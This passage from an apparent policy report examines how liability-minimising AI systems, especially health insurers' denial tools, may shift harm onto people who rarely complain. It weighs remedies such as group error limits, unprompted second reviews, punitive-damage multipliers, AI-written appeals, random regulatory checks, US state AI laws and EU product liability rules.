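Counting harm doesn't always prevent drift. When the insurer has only 1,000 reviews and error rates are equal, it can still give every review to group A without raising total harm.

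Unlike an equal-accuracy mandate, a limit on each group's error rate can't be met just by giving the better-served group worse service. Suppose no group may have a wrongful denial rate above 6%. The insurer could comply by moving 500 reviews from group A to group B, but this would raise its liability by $112,000. Buying 500 more reviews for group B would cost $25,000 and save $16,000 in liability, a net cost of $9,000. Group A loses nothing if the insurer can buy more reviews, but otherwise the limit protects group B by making service worse for group A.

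The nearest evidence comes from Upstart, which used a threshold for approval rates rather than errors. Upstart agreed to search for a less discriminatory model whenever a group's approval rate fell below 90% of the comparison group's, but the threshold did not settle whether Upstart had to use a model it found. The monitor, Relman Colfax, identified an alternative that would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants and would probably have been viable. Upstart rejected the monitor's test for how much accuracy an alternative could lose, arguing that its lenders and investors are very sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that lenders may rarely or never adopt an alternative if it must exactly match the original model's accuracy.

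An organization can game a group limit by drawing the groups broadly. A group of 1,000 patients with 60 wrongful denials meets the 6% limit, even if 32 of those denials fall on the 200 patients who speak little English, a rate of 16%. Grouping patients by their predicted chance of contesting a denial would make this disparity harder to hide. The organization could also meet the limit by refusing to serve people in the worst-served group.

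### A second review that nobody has to request

An insurer could have someone check every denial without waiting for an appeal. If 13% of denials are wrong, as in the inspector general's sample, and each check costs $50, the insurer would spend about $385 for each wrongful denial it found, assuming the reviewers missed none.

Some hospitals do something similar when patients are injured. Duff-Brown (2017), in a news article for Stanford Medicine, describes a study by Michelle Mello and colleagues of six Massachusetts hospitals. The hospitals investigated serious injuries, told patients what had happened, and offered compensation if substandard care had caused serious harm. Of the 989 cases they reviewed between 2013 and 2015, only 60 began with notice that a patient intended to sue. About 9% of the cases met the criteria for compensation, and 5% led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit. The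 median payment was $75,000.

These results suggest that hospitals can investigate injuries nobody has complained about without causing a flood of lawsuits, though insurers helped fund the study. An earlier modelling study, *Disclosure of medical injury to patients* (2007), found that forecasts of less litigation did not hold up, and that the more pressing question was how much litigation might grow. The findings may differ because the Massachusetts hospitals offered compensation as well as an explanation. *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) adds that the past 25 years have shown how hard it is to make openness about harm a reliable practice.

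A second review can easily become a formality if the reviewer usually accepts the system's answer. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors helped decide which of the higher-scoring patients to enrol. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen. Eligibility rules also affected enrolment, but the doctors seem to have corrected little of the software's bias. Reviews would be safer if reviewers decided before seeing the system's answer. An insurer could also avoid the second review by repeatedly asking for more documents instead of issuing a denial.

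### Using complaints to find faults but not to reward the system

Complaints are still useful for finding faults. When one patient complains, staff can look for the same mistake in other files, including those of patients who stayed silent. But the system's score should not rise because fewer people complained. Its training labels should come from expert checks, even though these cost more and provide fewer examples.

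Hospitals again offer a loose parallel. In *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025) argue that investigations led by a patient-safety leader are more likely to reveal hazards than traditional responses concerned with litigation. They support this approach, and their argument is not about training AI, so it is weak evidence that the separation would work in software.

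The separation fails if complaints influence the system by another route. Managers who release whichever version draws the fewest complaints, or whose bonuses depend on complaint numbers, will bring back the objective that the developers removed. Deleting training conversations that drew complaints could also fail, as filtering did with the chatbot trained on user ratings.

### Who pays, and why lawyers may object

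These changes cost some departments more than others. If the insurer reviews group B's files, the claims department spends $50,000 and legal spending falls by $32,000. A claims manager responsible only for the $50,000 has more reason to object than the company as a whole. Someone in charge of both budgets would still have to accept a net loss of $18,000. Developers may also have to accept that a model trained on harm scores worse on the measure they used to report.

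A legal department whose job is to minimize liability may object to measuring unreported harm at all, because the results could become evidence in a lawsuit or lead more people to make claims. If nobody checks group B's files, its 100 wrongful denials lead to 5 contests and cost the insurer $40,000. If the insurer finds all 100 and tells the patients, and half of them contest, the cost rises to $400,000.

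A consumer protection case against Meta provides direct evidence of lawyers restricting research for this reason, though the research was about teenagers' mental health. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025) describes messages from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta researchers relayed their lawyers' advice. The judge wrote that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research to reduce Meta's potential liability. She found probable cause to lift the confidentiality that normally protects legal advice, but did not decide whether Meta had committed fraud or other misconduct.

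Business groups consider such advice routine. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that lawyers need to review drafts so that one employee's speculation doesn't read like the company's conclusion. It also notes that two California courts refused to lift confidentiality for the same documents, one of them because Meta still had the versions from before and after the advice. The D.C. Court of Appeals declined to intervene in July 2026, finding no clear and indisputable error, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). Meta did not challenge the accuracy of the messages, though the courts disagree about whether they should stay confidential.

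Legal objections to research can be especially damaging when the people at risk are unlikely to report harm themselves. Savage (2025), who had researched young people's use of Meta's virtual reality products, told the Senate in written answers that Meta's legal department never permitted research with children under 13. Such research raises its own privacy and consent problems. Meta denies the wider allegation that it covered up harm to children, according to MyJoyOnline.

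An organization can reduce the conflict by assigning the measurement to someone who isn't evaluated on liability, such as a hospital's patient-safety leader. And people who manage liability don't always oppose looking for unreported harm. The risk managers in the Massachusetts study thought the reviews were worth the time, even though few reviews ended in a settlement.

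## What can law and regulators change?

An insurer that checks denials nobody has appealed pays for reviews its competitors can skip. Lawmakers could reduce that disadvantage by making it more expensive to harm people who rarely complain, by making complaints easier, or by having regulators look for harm themselves. The laws show what companies must do, but the evidence that these measures would stop harm from shifting is indirect, because no study appears to have tested them on a liability-minimizing system.

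### Dividing damages by the chance of paying them

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The usual formula divides the harm by the probability that the injurer has to pay. If H is the harm and p is that probability, total damages are H/p, and expected liability is

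p × H/p = H

A firm that pays for one injury in four would pay four times the harm each time, so its payments would, on average, cover all the harm it causes.

In the earlier example of two groups of patients, group A contests 40% of wrongful denials, group B contests 5%, and each contested denial costs the insurer $8,000. Suppose that each wrongful denial also does $8,000 of harm and that every contest succeeds. The formula raises the sanction to $20,000 in group A and $160,000 in group B, so the insurer's expected liability for a wrongful denial is $8,000 in both. A review then saves the insurer $640 in either group, up from $256 in group A and $32 in group B, so the insurer no longer gains by checking group A first.

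This requires a different multiplier for each group. A uniform multiplier makes firms more careful without changing whom they protect first. If courts based it on the average contest rate of 22.5%, every contested denial would cost about $35,600, and a review would save about $1,138 in group A and $142 in group B. At $50 a review, the insurer would check everyone's files. But if its staff had time for only 1,000 reviews, it would still give them all to group A.

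### Bedbugs at a Motel 6

A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc.* (Posner, 2003), a case about a Chicago motel. In 1998, an exterminator offered to spray every room for $500, but the motel refused. By 2000, insects were biting guests, who demanded refunds. That November, the motel rented a brother and sister a room it had marked as off limits until treated. A jury awarded each of them $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages.

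Posner, who wrote the opinion upholding the award, reasoned that a wrongdoer who is caught half the time should pay twice as much when caught. The motel had profited by hiding the infestation, and refunds may have cost less than closing for fumigation. He also considered how the victims would find a lawyer. The company wanted to limit punitive damages to $20,000 per victim, making the whole case worth $50,000. A lawyer charging 33–40% could then have earned at most $20,000 for fighting a stubborn company. Under the jury's award, the fee could exceed $125,000. A larger award can therefore raise the contest rate as well as the cost of each contest.

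The court did not estimate what share of bitten guests made the motel pay. Each award was 38.2 times the compensation, which would fit the formula if about one bitten guest in 38 had done so. But Posner accepted that the amount was arbitrary and suspected that the jury had awarded $1,000 for each of the motel's 191 rooms. The case shows that a court can take escaped liability into account, but not that it can calculate the right multiplier.

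### Obstacles to using the multiplier

The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. Posner read this as a presumption with room for exceptions when the compensation is small. If a court caps the ratio at nine to one, total damages are ten times the harm, which restores the full incentive only where at least 10% of victims make the firm pay. Group B would need 19 to one. The limit therefore weakens the multiplier most for people who contest least. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, which is close to what the formula does.

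Courts usually reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, and a model's mistake will rarely qualify. Calandrillo (2012) argues that this requirement has no economic justification, because a firm that has escaped liability has too little reason to take care, whether its conduct was outrageous or merely careless. Many Americans would not benefit from removing the requirement, because those with health insurance from a private employer generally can't recover punitive damages for a wrongful denial. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, limits them mainly to the benefits they were owed.

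Even if a court were free to use the formula, it would need to know the contest rate. Random re-review can estimate that rate, but applying the multiplier may change it, because lawyers will look for group B claims if a successful one is worth $160,000. If the contest rate rose to 25% while courts kept using 5%, the expected liability for each wrongful denial would be $40,000, five times the harm.

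*Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) examines another problem, the windfall to the victim who sues. Some states take part of the award. The firm still pays the full amount, but less is left to attract a lawyer. A high multiplier for one group can also lead firms to withdraw from serving that group, since an insurer could avoid the $160,000 sanctions by attracting fewer customers from group B.

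### Barring race and sex from damages calculations

A legislature can more easily remove differences in damages that courts created. Since 2020, California has barred courts from reducing damages for lost earnings because of a victim's race, ethnicity or gender. Oregon later passed a similar law.

Such laws can help people whose lawyers do not object to the tables. White's *Making Black Lives Matter* found that lawyers for victims of police violence and unconstitutional prison conditions rarely challenge race-based tables and often agree to use them. One expert who had prepared thousands of lost-income estimates testified that nobody had ever asked him for figures that ignored race and sex. By 2019 only three American courts had rejected race-based tables, mostly because they doubted the tables' reliability.

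White illustrates the effect of race-based wage averages with Jordan Edwards, a Black 15-year-old whom a Texas police officer shot and killed in 2017. His lost earnings come to about $2.1 million using average wages for Black men and just under $3 million using average wages for white men. Both figures assume he would have worked every remaining year of his life and do not discount future earnings, so their ratio is more informative than the totals. Most such cases settle, and the estimates also influence the settlements.

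Courts can make these estimates without using race or sex. Israel has decided not to use race, gender, origin or religion to project the earnings of injured children and young adults, according to a review in Jotwell. California's law still allows differences based on income, and it does not make anyone more likely to sue. The law should weaken the incentive to protect some children less, but no study appears to have tested whether companies in California changed their precautions.

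### Does easier complaining change behavior?

*Going the Extra Mile* (Ba, 2018) offers some evidence on this question, though only by analogy, because it studies Chicago police officers rather than AI systems. It covers a period when investigators generally needed a sworn statement before they could fully pursue a complaint. Some people had to travel much farther than others to sign one, so Ba used distance to measure how hard it was to complain.

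Greater distance made people less likely to complete some kinds of complaint. Ba's results also suggest that officers behaved worse when complaining was harder. The effect on complaints is easier to establish than the effect on conduct, because neighbourhoods at different distances may differ in crime and policing, and because misconduct is hard to observe without complaints. Still, the study supports the hypothesis's claim that organizations or their staff respond to how easily people can complain, which most research on recourse does not test.

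A small improvement in recourse could be enough to change what the insurer does. At $50 a review, it starts checking group B's files once their contest rate rises from 5% to just over about 8%. Simpler forms, longer deadlines and a denial letter that explains how to appeal might achieve that. Automatic appeals would go further, since a patient who does nothing would get the same review as one who hires a lawyer. Medicare Advantage has automatic outside review, but only after a first appeal has failed.

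A class action can also cover people who have not complained. If a software fault costs 10,000 customers $30 each, hardly anyone will sue alone, but together their claims are worth $300,000. Robodebt's victims obtained additional compensation from the Australian government through a class action. In the United States, arbitration clauses often rule out class actions.

People can also miss out at the last step of a class action, when they have to claim their share. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, studied consumer settlements that required people to file a claim and in 2019 reported a median claims rate of 9%. If the company must pay out a fixed sum, it still pays for harming customers who don't file, but if it keeps whatever nobody claims, it again saves money when they don't. Sending payments automatically solves this where the company knows whom it harmed.

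### Appeals written by AI

AI tools can now write an appeal from a patient's medical records, insurance documents and clinical guidelines. Some charge a fee and others are free, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). The press promotes them as a way for patients to respond to insurers' own AI, as in Semuels's *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (*Time*, 2026).

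Figures on the income, age or education of people who use AI for insurance appeals are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about banks and other financial companies. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in these complaints by late 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas with less education (19.9% versus 17.4%) but much lower outside cities (10.9% versus 18.2%). *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin) analyzes more than a million complaints to the same agency and finds that those written with AI were more likely to win some relief.

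This is weak but encouraging evidence that AI could narrow the gap between well-educated people and others. It compares areas rather than individuals and includes only people who complained. If AI only improves letters that people would have written anyway, it does little for those who would not have complained.

The insurer's response depends on which group's contest rate AI raises. If AI raises group B's rate from 5% to 10%, the insurer begins reviewing group B's files at $50 each. If AI instead raises group A's rate from 40% to 70% and leaves group B's unchanged, the insurer has even more reason to favour group A when reviewers are scarce.

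AI that helps file appeals could matter most at small clinics, because providers start many appeals and some lack the staff to file them. A clinic that automatically contests every doubtful denial would protect patients who don't know they can appeal. But large hospitals can buy these tools too, and KFF notes that providers also use AI to choose billing codes that pay more. Insurers may respond with more automated checks.

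Privacy concerns may discourage some patients from using AI letter-writing tools. A KFF poll found that 77% of the public worries about the privacy of health information given to AI tools, and the main federal health privacy law does not cover the technology companies that make them. A letter-writing tool also cannot help someone who does not realize that a denial was wrong.

### Enforcement that does not wait for a complaint

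A regulator can simplify the multiplier by setting the probability of detection itself. Suppose it rechecks a random 5% of denials and fines the insurer for each wrongful one it finds. Each wrongful denial then has a 5% chance of leading to a fine in both group A and group B, and nobody has to estimate a contest rate. In the earlier example, an extra $225 of expected cost per wrongful denial would make it worthwhile for the insurer to check group B's files, so a fine of just over $4,500 would be enough. This is far below the $160,000 the multiplier required, partly because the fine only has to make the review worthwhile, not charge the insurer for all the harm.

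American agencies have acted against automated denials without relying on individual appeals. In a case KFF describes, the Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without evaluating whether each treatment was medically necessary. The company settled, and a fund now compensates patients whose claims the company improperly denied. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI.

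Several states have given regulators or the public more information about denials. The table combines provisions that KFF and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) describe.

| State | In force | Information or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Already in force | Commissioner can inspect automated review systems at any time |
| Maryland | June 1, 2026 | Quarterly reports of denials, with power to investigate large increases |
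| Washington | June 11, 2026 | Annual reports on denials made with AI's help |
| Alabama | October 1, 2026 | Annual certification of accuracy monitoring and safeguards against discrimination |
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | Periodic accuracy audits |
| Utah | January 1, 2027 | Public approval and denial statistics |

Denial statistics are better than complaint statistics because they include patients who did not object. But they do not show which denials were wrong, and a statewide average can hide a rising denial rate at clinics whose patients seldom appeal. Reporting denials and appeals separately for each type of provider would make such a rise easier to see. The national figures that large insurers had to publish for the first time in 2026 also lack this breakdown.

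Insurance regulators can also ask for the results of companies' own tests. By April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Under the bulletin, insurers should control the risks of AI, and regulators may request information about how insurers validate and audit their models. Regulators could use these requests to ask whether a system considers how likely a patient is to appeal.

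### American limits on automated denials

More than a dozen states now restrict how health insurers use AI to deny care. Seven passed laws in 2026, according to RISE Health, and California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland already had them. As of December 2026, the new laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are in force, those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in 2028. Most of these states require a qualified person to make or approve a denial on medical grounds. Arizona, for example, requires a health care provider to review such a case independently before the insurer denies it, according to KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

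These laws could help patients who never appeal, because the review happens before the denial. But they do not require reviewers to take equal care with everyone. An insurer could comply by having a doctor sign every denial while giving more time to the ones patients seem likely to contest. An insurer could also use software to choose which claims to approve immediately and which to examine closely. KFF Health News reports that Cigna's chief executive told Congress AI is "never used for a denial". Even if no insurer uses AI to deny claims, AI could still influence whose claims are examined closely.

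Illinois's 2026 law addresses one form of selective treatment more directly. It covers downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one a doctor billed. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) reports that insurers may not use downcoding to target clinicians who treat complex or chronically ill patients.

Many patients gain nothing from these laws. ERISA exempts private employers' self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself, from most state insurance law, and most workers with job-based insurance are in such plans. Almost all the laws cover only decisions about medical necessity, so they may not help someone whose insurer says the plan excludes a treatment. An employer can still write rules into its own insurance contracts. Connecticut announced rules on AI for its state employees' health plans in September 2026 (Golvala,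 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

Medicare Advantage plans follow federal rules instead. Insurers may not base a denial on software that ignores a patient's individual circumstances, and a health care professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. The Trump administration did not adopt a rule proposed in 2024 to address bias in these insurers' AI.

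Congress could override some of the state protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to suspend state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override them while giving AI companies a legal duty of care. KFF warns that federal preemption could cancel limits on automated denials, though the administration says states should keep general laws that protect consumers.

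### The retreat from disparate-impact enforcement

Disparate-impact law forbids some practices that harm a protected group disproportionately without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. It suits cases like the tax audits, where an algorithm produced a racial gap without using race. Agencies can also look for such gaps in a company's records, so the people affected do not have to discover them.

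In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules as low a priority as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, then decided to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money.

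The retreat weakens some people's recourse more than others'. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims to court themselves, because Congress wrote that right into employment law, but those who relied on the commission lose more than those who can afford a lawyer. People harmed by a recipient of federal money often can't sue, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals may not sue to enforce the kind of rules the Justice Department has now repealed, so they depended on the government to act.

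Disparate-impact law never fully covered drift, because it protects groups defined by traits such as race and sex, not by their lack of legal recourse.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Even a careful manufacturer must pay for the harm its defective product causes. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), the directive abolishes a €500 threshold for property damage and covers the loss of private data.

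Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains that an injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

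The directive should help people injured by a faulty medical device or robot, especially if they could not have afforded to investigate the software themselves. It does much less for the people in most of this report's examples. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive covers harm to people but not money lost through an AI agent's mistakes. A wrongly refused refund, insurance payment or tax credit would not be covered. Claimants still need to recognize their injury and find a lawyer.

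EU countries have to write the directive into national law, but not all have done so. Germany published its law in October. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4, Januschewsky reports. A directive generally gives private parties no rights against each other until it is written into national law, so people injured in Austria may have to wait longer for the new protections.

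In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for negligence or other fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. This could have helped a job applicant who was rejected by a discriminatory system and whose loss falls outside product liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

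Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over reviving AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. That law regulates how companies develop and use AI and lets authorities fine them, but it does not compensate victims. Its fines could protect people who never sue, if authorities look for harm beyond the complaints they receive.

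### The case against more liability

More liability costs money, and not all of the added spending prevents harm. If the insurer in the earlier example buys reviews at $50 each, the multiplier leads it to check 1,000 more files for $50,000. Wrongful denials fall from 120 to 40, but sanctions rise from $104,000 to $320,000 because one contested denial in group B now costs as much as eight in group A. The insurer's total costs rise by $266,000, or $133 for each of the 2,000 patients, and it may pass much of this on through higher premiums.

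Supporters can reply that only $50,000 of this pays for additional reviews, which by the earlier estimate prevent $400,000 of harm, while $216,000 goes to patients and their lawyers. But the lawyers' time is also a real cost. *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that the usual principle of setting damages equal to harm no longer holds when litigation costs are counted. A multiplier that accounts only for escaped liability can therefore be wrong even if the contest rate is correct.

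Higher damages also attract weak claims. With $160,000 at stake, a claim with only a 10% chance of success is worth $16,000 on average, and a company may settle it to avoid legal costs. This concern is reasonable, since most of the malpractice claims that researchers matched to hospital records in Utah and Colorado involved no negligence. An expert review before anyone files a lawsuit could remove some weak claims and would also correct some mistakes for patients without a lawyer. Random checks by regulators avoid the problem because they do not pay anyone to bring a case.

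Finally, companies may withdraw or raise prices. American health insurers that sell to individuals cannot refuse applicants for being ill, so they are less free to withdraw than a clinic or an AI developer, but they can leave a region or cover care at fewer hospitals. Smaller but more likely penalties give companies less reason to leave than rare, very large awards. They also spread the cost more evenly among companies, because a company whose customers rarely sue can no longer charge less by leaving their injuries uncompensated.
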